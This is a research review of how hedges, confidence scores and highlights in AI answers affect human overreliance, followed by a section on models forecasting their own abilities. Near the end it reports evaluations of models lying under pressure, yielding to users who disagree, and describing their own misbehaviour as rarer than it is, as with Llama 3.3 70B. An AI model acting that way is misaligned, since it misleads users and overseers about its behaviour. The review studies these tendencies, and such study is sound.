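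### Effects on wrong and right answers

An unplanned exploratory analysis separates questions the AI answered wrongly from those it answered correctly. The table restates the results as errors of reliance. For the group without AI, the figures show how often people, on their own, gave the same wrong answer as the AI or missed a question it got right.

| Group and type of answer | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
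|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35.3% | 22.1% |
| Plain answers only | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Both hedges reduced overreliance, but people still accepted about half of the wrong answers that included one. The impersonal hedge also caused clear underreliance, as the share of right answers people rejected rose from 5.2% to 16.9%. Overall accuracy barely differed between hedged and plain answers because losses on right answers partly offset the gains on wrong ones.

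The first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers even when the answer had no hedge (56.4%, against 67.0% in the group that never saw a hedge). Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made people more careful with all of them. This would explain how the group became more accurate without doing much better on the hedged questions. The evidence is only suggestive, because the estimates for the two groups come from separate statistical models and the paper includes no test of this difference.

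Hedging some answers could also lead users to trust the unhedged ones too much. One participant in the first-person group wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time". On average, though, neither hedging group accepted noticeably more wrong unhedged answers than the group that saw no hedges.

The benefit depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. This one was wrong half the time, while people without it were right about three quarters of the time, so almost anything that made them rely on it less would have helped. For first-person hedges, adding one to an answer raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points if the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points if the AI was right. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, randomly placed hedges break even when

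3.0*p* = 8.4(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* of about 74%. For impersonal hedges, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, so the break-even point is about 57%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, a randomly placed first-person hedge would lower accuracy by about 2 points and an impersonal one by about 9. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and they leave out any general increase in caution. They do suggest that a result from a search engine with 50% accuracy should not be applied directly to a much better one.

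### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. They link this to earlier research on persuasion, which found that first-person messages engage people more.

Participants' comments suggest another explanation. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group and 7.4% of the impersonal group cited the AI's own limitations. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5%, against 41.3% of the first-person group). Someone who takes "I'm not sure" as a sign of a weak system has reason to doubt all its answers, while someone who takes "It's not clear" as a comment on the question has reason to doubt only that answer. The pattern of errors in the table fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

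The evidence that the two kinds of hedge differ is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. First-person hedges differed significantly from plain answers in agreement, confidence in the AI and accuracy, while impersonal hedges did not. But this does not show that the hedges differed from each other. A direct comparison found only one significant difference, in people's willingness to use the system in future, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with plain answers.

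On individual answers, the impersonal hedge appeared to have the larger effect. It lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

The phrases differed in meaning as well as grammar. Some first-person hedges included "I would guess" or "I'd guess that", while every impersonal one used "it seems like". A guess sounds less reliable than an impression, so people may have responded partly to how much doubt the phrase expressed. The experiment therefore gives developers good reason to test both forms with users, but not enough reason to prefer one.

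People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, which matches what Zhou and colleagues found in their trivia games. But they made better decisions than people who saw plain answers, so a company that chose wording by user satisfaction could choose the version that leads to more mistakes.

### Later tests of strength and sources

In a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee, 156 people played a version of Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a simulated language model. The model's advice expressed low, medium or high uncertainty, in phrases ranging from "I'm sure that" to "It could be". Medium uncertainty produced the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate.

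A chatbot should not always sound moderately unsure, because a constant tone is as uninformative as a constant confidence rating of "80%". High trust is also a poor goal when the advice is often wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks or weaker models. Their result may reflect the game they used, in which players must weigh several plausible words and tentative suggestions are natural. A yes-or-no question about a drug leaves less room for tentative suggestions.

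A hedge may also affect whether people look at the sources an answer cites. Sohn, Hong and Park studied this in a pilot, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, presented at a workshop in November 2025. Six people answered obscure trivia questions with a chatbot whose answers were right half the time. Each answer linked to a source that either supported it or was clearly unrelated, and some answers began with "I'm not sure". Participants could open the source but not search elsewhere.

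Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Across all answers, hedges lowered acceptance from 60.0% to 50.0% when the source was unrelated and from 63.3% to 56.7% when it supported the answer.

Sohn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that hedges reduce acceptance mainly where the source gives no support. However, each percentage comes from 60 answers. Hedges lowered acceptance by six answers in one case and four in the other, so the interaction is a difference of only two answers out of 240.

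The published rates imply that when participants had not opened an answer's source, they accepted nearly all answers with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. They had no obvious reason to favor answers with unrelated sources if they had not looked at them, so the pattern may come from chance or an error in the figures.

The results also do not measure overreliance, because a correct answer can come with an unrelated source. A participant who rejected the answer for that reason would be underrelying on the AI. The increase in source checking is the more useful finding, and it agrees with what Kim and colleagues' participants reported about their searches. But six people are too few to estimate the size of the increase.

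### Hedges in recorded conversations

In all these experiments, researchers chose the questions that people answered. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined what users did in real conversations, using 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two public collections, ShareChat, which contains conversations that users had shared publicly, and WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to have recorded.

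A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sorted the users' messages into four groups:

- *Checking* meant asking for evidence or confirmation without offering a different answer, as in "Are you sure?"
- *Challenging* meant disputing the answer, pointing out an error or proposing a correction. A message that both checked and challenged counted as challenging.
- *Accepting* meant carrying on without visibly doing either. The user did not have to express agreement.
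- The remaining messages did not respond to a claim or recommendation that anyone could check, or were too ambiguous to interpret.

The first three groups contained 368,644 messages, of which 28.7% were checks or challenges. One person reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. The review did not measure how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

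Biswas and Lin detected most features of the chatbots' answers by searching for set wording. They use "disclaimer" to mean a caution within an answer about its limits or conditions, not a fixed notice the interface shows with every answer. For each feature, they compared the ratios of checking to accepting and of challenging to accepting between answers with and without it. They adjusted for the conversation's opening topic and purpose, the model, and the answer's length and place in the conversation. In these comparisons, a ratio of 1 means no association.

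| Feature of the answer | Checking relative to accepting | Challenging relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Suggestion to check | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |

All these associations are statistically significant except the one between confident wording and checking. The association for uncertainty is very small. If 15 users checked a plain answer for every 100 who accepted it, a ratio of 1.10 would mean 16.5 checks per 100 acceptances after an uncertain answer. In ShareChat, users checked uncertain answers 0.55 percentage points more often than others and challenged them 0.83 points more often. In WildChat, neither association was statistically reliable.

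Users' responses also varied by task. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users challenged uncertain answers less often than other answers, by about 2.9 percentage points. They checked uncertain answers slightly more often, but the increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In conversations that began with a search for information, challenges were 17 points more common after a refusal. For practical guidance, uncertainty had no clear association with how often users challenged or checked answers.

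The 11 features that Biswas and Lin recorded were weak predictors of what a user would do next, even together. A model that used all 11 had an average AUROC of 0.551 on new conversations, little better than guessing. One that used only the opening topic, the user's purpose and the position in the conversation reached 0.592.

### Why the associations do not show cause

Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random, so they could attribute differences between their groups to the hedges. In ordinary conversations, a chatbot may hedge because a question is hard, and users may check the answer for the same reason. Users would then check hedged answers more often even if they ignored the hedges. Adjusting for broad topic does not remove this problem, because questions on the same topic vary greatly in difficulty.

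Refusals have a simpler explanation, since a user who replies "You can answer that" may be objecting to the refusal itself without doubting any fact in the answer. Biswas and Lin tested one feature at a time, so their ratio for disclaimers includes the effects of other features that tend to appear in the same answers.

The labels may also introduce bias. The model that sorted users' messages also read the chatbot's answer, so a hedge in the answer could have made the model more likely to label an unclear reply as a check. Comparing these labels with ones based on the user's message alone would help measure this bias.

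Other features of the data could hide a real effect. The search for uncertain wording included phrases such as "may be", which often don't express the model's doubt. "The rash may be itchy", for example, is a confident statement about a symptom that varies. A reviewer checked about 20 answers flagged as uncertain and found that 72% of the flags were correct. Such wording is also too common to stand out, appearing in 62% of Grok's answers. "I'm not sure, but" at the start of a medical answer is much harder to miss, and about nine in ten participants in Kim and colleagues' hedging groups said they had noticed it.

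Conversation records also omit the most useful response to a hedge, which is to check the answer somewhere else. If a user confirmed the answer with a web search and continued chatting, Biswas and Lin's method would count the next message as accepting. If the user found an error and left, there would be no next message and the answer would not be in the data. The extra web searches that Kim and colleagues' participants reported after first-person hedges would therefore not appear in these records.

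The records also do not show which answers were wrong, so we cannot tell whether users were challenging wrong answers or right ones. The associations therefore cannot show whether hedges reduced overreliance or increased underreliance. A chatbot company could test this by randomly adding or removing hedges in live conversations, recording which sources users opened, and having experts check a sample of the answers.

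## Hedges that mark real errors and hedges that do not

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (September 2026) instead compared hedges that researchers placed on known errors with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty.

### A puzzle with a hidden board

The same researchers had developed the task for an earlier experiment, reported in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). People and GPT-4.1 worked in pairs, by text chat, to rebuild patterns of four pieces. One partner saw the target pattern, and the other chose from 24 pieces, many of them alike. Pairs solved more puzzles when the partner giving instructions could also see the other's board. The pairs did not improve over the four puzzles.

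In the later study's recordings, the person gave the instructions and the AI placed the pieces on a board the person could not see. If the person asked for the pink spiral, the AI might have two, one turning clockwise and one counterclockwise. GPT-4.1 often replied by repeating the instruction, which did not tell the person which piece it had chosen.

### How well the model's confidence tracked its errors

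GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in 53% of 554 recorded placements. The researchers measured its confidence in each choice in two ways. They recorded the probability it assigned to the piece's number as it wrote its move. In a separate request, they showed it the same conversation and had it state a probability for each of the 24 pieces.

| Measure of confidence | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
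| Probability of the piece's number | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Separately stated probability | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The separately stated probabilities were much better calibrated but no better at distinguishing right placements from wrong ones. The difference in AUROC was only 0.003 and not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract reports better discrimination. Rescaling the first set of probabilities by a single constant also brought ECE down to 0.16. The advantage of asking separately is that it works with models such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose word probabilities the researchers could not access.

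The researchers changed the instructions and the pieces to see what affected the stated probabilities. Vague instructions such as "Place the next piece" made the models less accurate and led them to spread their probability over more pieces. Adding pieces that resembled the target also made them less accurate but barely increased their uncertainty. When adding these look-alikes changed GPT-4.1's top choice, the new choice was a look-alike 79% of the time, and the model was about as confident in it as in the old one. A hedge based on this uncertainty would therefore miss many of the errors caused by similar pieces, and those errors are also hard for the person to notice.

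### How often models asked or hedged

A model that is unsure which piece the person means can ask for clarification. The researchers replayed the recorded instructions to three models and counted how often each asked. When the pieces appeared as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

GPT-5 asked questions on 22% of the turns where the recorded AI had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% of those where it had chosen the right one, a significant difference. When the pieces were described in text, GPT-5 asked more often, but the difference between the two kinds of turn was no longer significant. The other two models asked too rarely to show any pattern.

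Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior with ordinary factual questions in *Wrong with Confidence*. They gave five open-weight models 142 questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 34% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

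The models' wording gave little sign of these guesses. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, but the difference was not significant. Across both versions of the questions, 75% of wrong answers had no hedge, and the strength of the wording separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56.

### What the description and the hedge each contributed

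For the human part of the puzzle study, 210 people read recorded conversations from the point of view of the person giving instructions. They rated how likely it was that the AI had placed the intended piece and how confident it sounded. They then chose whether to continue, ask for a change, ask the AI to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction. Choosing to continue counted as accepting the placement. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of five versions:

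- the AI's original message (41 people);
- the original message plus a precise description of the piece it had placed (42 people);
- the description, plus a hedge on some of the placements that the researchers knew were wrong (42 people);
- the description, plus the same hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was high (42 people);
- the original message plus a view of the board (43 people).

The AI was right less often in these conversations, about 36% of the time, because they came from the first two puzzles, which were played without a shared view. The last column below shows the share of accepted placements that would be right, calculated from that figure.

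| Version | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements accepted | Share of accepted placements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% | 37% |
| Description | 57% | 79% | 44% |
| Description, hedges on known errors | 36% | 74% | 54% |
| Description, hedges from model's uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 41% |
| Original message, visible board | 30% | 65% | 55% |

People who saw only the original messages could not tell right placements from wrong ones. They had little basis for judging, because they saw neither the board nor the available pieces, and the messages often contained no new information. Still, they tended to trust the AI, rating its placements 78% likely to be right on average.

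The study's main result is that people accepted 36% of wrong placements, down from 78%. Half of that drop came from the description alone, which contained no hedge and did not make the AI sound any less confident. The description let people compare the piece the AI had placed with the one they wanted, so they accepted fewer wrong placements and just as many right ones. The drop in wrong acceptances and the improvement in telling right from wrong were both statistically significant.

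Hedges on known errors lowered acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 percentage points, but the statistical evidence for this step is weaker. The drop was barely significant (p = 0.049). The gap between acceptance of right and wrong placements widened by 16 points, which was significant after correction for the tests on that outcome but not after correction for all 60 tests. The gap in people's likelihood ratings did not widen significantly.

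The 36% figure covers all the wrong placements, only about half of which had a hedge. People accepted 34% of the hedged errors, compared with 59% of the same errors when they saw only the description. They also accepted fewer of the errors without a hedge, 37% compared with 51%, though the paper reports no test of that difference. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges on some messages seem to have made people more careful with the rest. Here the extra care did little harm, probably because people could use the descriptions to confirm that a placement was right.

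People who could see the board did about as well as those who saw hedges on known errors. The study found no significant difference between their decisions, but with about 42 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate one.

### Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty

A real chatbot does not know which of its answers are wrong, so it would have to use its own uncertainty to decide when to hedge. The researchers measured this uncertainty as entropy, calculated from the probability *p* that the model gave to each piece:

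entropy = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*)

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one piece, and about 3.2 when it splits it equally among all 24. The researchers added a hedge when entropy was above 1.34, which is roughly the entropy of an even split among four pieces.

This rule hedged 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedges marked an error. But about 64% of all placements were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on these turns, the same as guessing, compared with 0.65 on the full set of recordings.

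False alarms made people less likely to accept correct placements. People accepted 87% of the correct placements that the rule wrongly flagged when they saw only the description, but 49% when a hedge was added. For the errors that the rule caught, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%. Acceptance with a hedge was therefore between 40% and 50% whether or not the placement was right. The figures for false alarms come from only 13 placements, and the researchers did not test that drop for significance.

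The paper concludes that such hedges "can do more harm than good". The averages point that way, since people accepted fewer right placements than with the description alone (60%, compared with 79%) and only slightly fewer wrong ones. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how well people told right placements from wrong ones. These hedges were less useful than hedges on known errors, with a gap between acceptance of right and wrong placements that was 27 points smaller, a statistically significant difference.

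### Whether placement matters more than presence

Comparing the two hedging groups is a good test of whether it matters where hedges appear. Both groups saw the same wording and a similar number of hedges (36 placed on known errors for one group, 42 placed according to the model's uncertainty for the other). The AI sounded equally unsure to both groups, and they accepted about the same share of placements overall, 51% and 54%. Yet one group accepted right placements 37 points more often than wrong ones, while the other group's gap was only 10 points. The earlier example with 100 answers shows the same pattern.

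But the experiment compared perfectly placed hedges with nearly random ones. It did not test hedges that are right most of the time, the best that a real system could offer. Newer models' uncertainty predicted errors somewhat better than GPT-4.1's, but still weakly. Hedging the more uncertain half of GPT-5.5's placements would have flagged 68% of its errors, but also 41% of its correct placements.

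Participants were also judging recorded moves, so their choices did not affect the puzzle, and the AI did not reply if they asked it to check a piece. They had little reason to look closely, which may be why even those who could see the board accepted 30% of wrong placements and rejected 35% of right ones. In a live game, people might take more care, and a question prompted by an unnecessary hedge might add only a few seconds.

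Two studies of highlighting also suggest that placement matters. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct code written by Codex, a 2022 model. One version highlighted the parts to which the model had given a low probability. Another highlighted about as many characters, but in the parts that other programmers had changed when fixing the same code.

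Programmers finished in an average of 8.6 minutes with highlights based on other people's edits, 9.6 minutes with highlights based on the model's probabilities, and 9.3 minutes with no highlights. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlight was clearly significant. Their code passed 50% of the tests with edit-based highlights, 30% with probability-based highlights and 38% with none, but these differences were not significant. The more useful highlights required other people to have already fixed the same code, which is rarely possible in practice.

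Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, used a method that is easier to apply. GPT-5 compared each sentence of an AI's answer with its source documents and highlighted any sentence that the documents contradicted or did not support. Twelve people who used the answers to take quizzes about fictional companies got 78% of the questions right without highlights and 84% with them. They got 88% right when contradicted and unsupported sentences had separate colors, and 87% when explanations were added, but neither change was a clear improvement on simple highlights.

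GPT-5 labeled 97% of the sentences correctly, far better targeting than the puzzle models' uncertainty could provide. But its job was easier, because it could check the documents and the researchers had planted the errors. In a final round, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half the problems. People got 79% of those problems right and 90% of the others. This fits the idea that badly placed marks are harmful, but the two sets contained different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

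### Uncertainty for a whole answer, each step or each word

Highlights can show users where an answer may be wrong, while a hedge at the start applies to the whole answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, May 2026) tested whether this more detailed information helps. In the experiment, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions, including the one about spironolactone and acne. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web.

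One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, which the model generated when prompted. A third saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, based on the probability the model assigned to each word.

| Uncertainty shown for | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct final answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
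|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 17% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 55% | 23% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 52% | 18% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 57% | 11% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading individual words significantly increased agreement with the AI, from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people trusted the AI more without getting better at spotting its errors.

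The diagram of reasoning steps did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them less likely to check other sources. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant did not check because the AI had already summarized the key information. Both the diagram and the single percentage significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

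Finer detail helps only if it points to the false part of an answer. A word's probability depends partly on how many other words would fit, which Vasconcelos and colleagues illustrate with the naming of a variable in code. A true statement may therefore contain low-probability words because it could be phrased in many ways, while every word in a false statement may have a high probability. Users may also assume that a mostly unshaded answer is reliable.

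High confidence in a reasoning step can be justified even when another claim in the same answer is false. GPT-4o mini correctly explained that spironolactone counters the hormones involved in acne, but it falsely claimed that the drug had FDA approval for that use. Confidence in the explanation would not make the claim about approval any more likely to be true.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays failed because models tend to be overconfident and the questions were hard. But the percentages for whole answers were reasonably well targeted. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the four right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Pairing each of these wrong answers with each of these right ones gives 12 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of them. Eight questions are too few to measure discrimination reliably, but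 these figures suggest that a well-targeted signal can still fail to help.

Users may not have known what to do with the percentages. On a yes-or-no question, an uncertainty of 87%, taken literally, would mean that the opposite answer was probably right. Yet the figure appeared below two paragraphs that argued for the AI's answer without expressing any doubt. Some participants said they didn't understand how the system arrived at its figures. The puzzle study's hedges were simpler, and people could compare the description beside them with the piece they had asked for.

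### Learning what a confidence signal means

People could also learn from experience how useful a signal is. Participants in the puzzle study could not do this because they did not find out which placements were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people feedback after every judgment. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched moving dots for a second, then saw the AI's answer about which color had more dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and earned one cent for each correct judgment. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

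People quickly learned to correct for an overconfident AI. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, it rose from 62% to 88%, about the same as with an AI whose confidence had not been shifted. People found it much harder to learn that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy in that group rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of the group were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds.

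The signal in this experiment was unusually informative. Someone who used it perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, whereas the puzzle models' uncertainty was only a little better than guessing. Feedback can teach users to adjust for confidence that is consistently too high or too low, but if a model hedges right and wrong answers equally often, users can at most learn to ignore the hedges.

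## Models' predictions of which tasks they can do

A model's prediction of whether it can do a task comes before the attempt, when the user can still give the task to another model, do it themselves or plan to check the result. Hedges and confidence ratings usually come later, with the answer. An accurate prediction could prevent some overreliance, but an inflated one could encourage it, because a user who reads "90% likely to succeed" has less reason to check.

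Researchers have tested models' predictions of which tasks they can do by comparing them with how the models then performed. No users acted on the predictions in these tests, so the results cannot show whether the predictions would have led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

### Forecasts on single coding problems

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on Python problems. Every model overestimated its success, even though Barkan, Black and Sourbut had warned the models that failing after a positive prediction would be "a very costly mistake". Most models still ranked the problems better than chance, tending to give higher probabilities to those they could solve.

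The researchers expected newer and more capable models to do much better, but only the Claude family showed a trend. Overconfidence fell and AUROC appeared to rise from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

The researchers turned off extended reasoning for these tests because a model that works through a problem in hidden text before it replies could solve a short coding problem there and then present the result as a forecast. The figures may not describe the same models with reasoning on.

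Reasoning made little difference to models' predictions in a related test. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, had models sort groups of four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves, with difficulty measured by both errors and answer length. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, although the reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%).

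Barkan and colleagues did not test people on the same coding problems, so it is unclear how well people would forecast their own success. They do cite an experiment with trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models were about as good as people, or better, at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 people with 18 models, mostly from 2025, on a broader set of tests that included judging whether they knew an answer. The best model beat the human average overall, but most models fell well short of people on the tests of self-awareness and of monitoring their own thinking.

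### Accepting or declining a job

Barkan and colleagues then had each model play a contractor whose earnings depended on predicting which jobs it could do. The model was offered nine programming jobs in sequence. Each job it accepted paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code, and the model saw the result before the next offer. Half the jobs were within its ability, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per offer. Each model went through 512 such sequences.

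If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit in dollars from accepting a job is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* − 1

A contractor who cares only about average profit should therefore accept whenever *p* is above 50%. In an invented example, a model considers ten jobs under these terms:

| Jobs | Real chance of success | Model's forecast | Real expected profit per job | Profit implied by the forecast |
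|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easy ones | 90% | 95% | $0.80 | $0.90 |
| Five hard ones | 20% | 60% | −$0.60 | $0.20 |

Every forecast is above 50%, so the model accepts all ten jobs. Its expected earnings are 5 × $0.80 − 5 × $0.60, or $1. Declining the hard jobs would have raised that to $4. The model ranks the jobs well, with an AUROC of about 0.85, but it loses money on the hard ones because it forecasts a 60% chance of success when the real chance is 20%.

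Requiring a forecast of at least 70% would correct these decisions without improving the forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something similar in the experiment. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half the jobs, the ideal share, and its profits rose. Its average forecast fell only a little and its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at predicting which jobs it could do.

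The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and kept earning about nothing, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. At the ninth offer, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

A user could make the same correction by acting only when the forecast is very high. Li and Steyvers' participants quickly learned to make this kind of correction, but they got feedback after every judgment. Someone who uses an agent for one large job has no chance to learn from repeated feedback.

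### Whether the decisions were rational

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were roughly rational given their inflated forecasts. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a forecast cutoff above which the model accepted jobs and below which it declined them. These cutoffs accounted for nearly all the decisions.

The models were also risk-averse, so they generally accepted a task only when their forecast chance of success was above the break-even point of 50%. A model with a cutoff of 70%, for example, acts as though losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much as gaining one (0.7 / 0.3).

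This is weaker evidence of rationality than it may seem. Each model wrote its forecast and its decision in the same line, so the decision may simply have followed from the forecast it had just written. The researchers also derived a utility function for each model, a scale of how much it values each level of profit. These functions always rose with profit, as a rational agent's should, but the method produces a rising function for any set of cutoffs between 0% and 100%, so the models could not have failed this part of the test.

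The models took their forecasts into account when they chose jobs, but they chose badly because the forecasts were too high.

### Forecasts during longer work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models forecast their success better once they have started a task, read the files and seen some of their changes work or fail. The test used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software. Ten OpenAI and Claude models, four of which used reasoning, could take up to 70 actions per task and estimated their chance of success after each one.

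Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated successes from failures, rose in the early steps because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would eventually complete. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models got better at separating successes from failures as they worked, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

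Later studies of agents also provide little evidence that forecasts improve steadily as a task progresses. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested agents on hard web research questions and found that confidence early in a task predicted failure only weakly. Confidence at the end was better calibrated, but it still averaged 65%, with an expected calibration error of 0.34.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covered GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It found that estimates made before coding work began separated successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work. A user who asks an agent halfway through a task whether it is going well may therefore learn less than they would expect, given how much of the task the agent has already done.

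Training might improve models' predictions of which tasks they can do. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the target is for an agent's confidence at each step to match its chance of completing the whole task.

### Why a self-prediction needs a comparison

In the job experiment, the researchers used only problems that either all the original models had solved or all of them had failed. A model could therefore choose well with a general sense of what is hard for AI, even if it knew nothing specific about its own abilities.

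In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models have knowledge about themselves beyond what they know about AI in general. They asked each model to predict its own behavior, then asked it the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has such self-knowledge, its answers about itself should predict its behavior better than its answers about AI agents in general.

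The study used nine models from six companies. Three were run both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries. The nine evaluations covered knowledge, giving in to a user who disagrees, demographic bias, lying under pressure and other behavior. Each evaluation measured a rate under several conditions. For example, the knowledge test measured the share of questions a model answered correctly in each exam subject.

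The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of +1 means the two rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no relationship. The last column shows the knowledge test alone.

| Basis for the prediction | All evaluations | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Description only, asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Description only, asked about AI in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
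| Model's own past results, asked about itself | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| The same past results, read by another model | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Models predicted their own behavior better when they saw the exact items than when they saw only a description. But asking them about AI in general worked just as well, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. Seeing the items seems to have helped models judge how AI assistants would respond, rather than giving them access to facts about themselves.

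The knowledge test is the closest of the nine to a capability forecast, and it is also the one where a lack of self-knowledge is least surprising. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in a model's results was particular to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models' results, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If *r* is 98% of *c*, the model-specific share is about 0.04, which was roughly the figure for the knowledge test. The models mostly found the same subjects hard, so each had almost no distinctive pattern of strengths to predict. The share was about 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow an airline's rules, so a lack of differences between models cannot explain the failure there.

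A user may not care whether a model's forecast comes from self-knowledge, as long as it is accurate. The source matters more when choosing between models, because forecasts based on the same general beliefs about AI will not show which model is better at a particular task. To learn which subjects a model is weak in, a user would do better to look up other models' test scores than to ask the model. Those scores had a correlation of +0.83 with the model's own results.

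The three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller models, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

### A bias in the model's favor

On the six evaluations where a high rate meant bad behavior, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 points when they saw the exact items. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer on any subject because a user disagreed, but it sometimes did.

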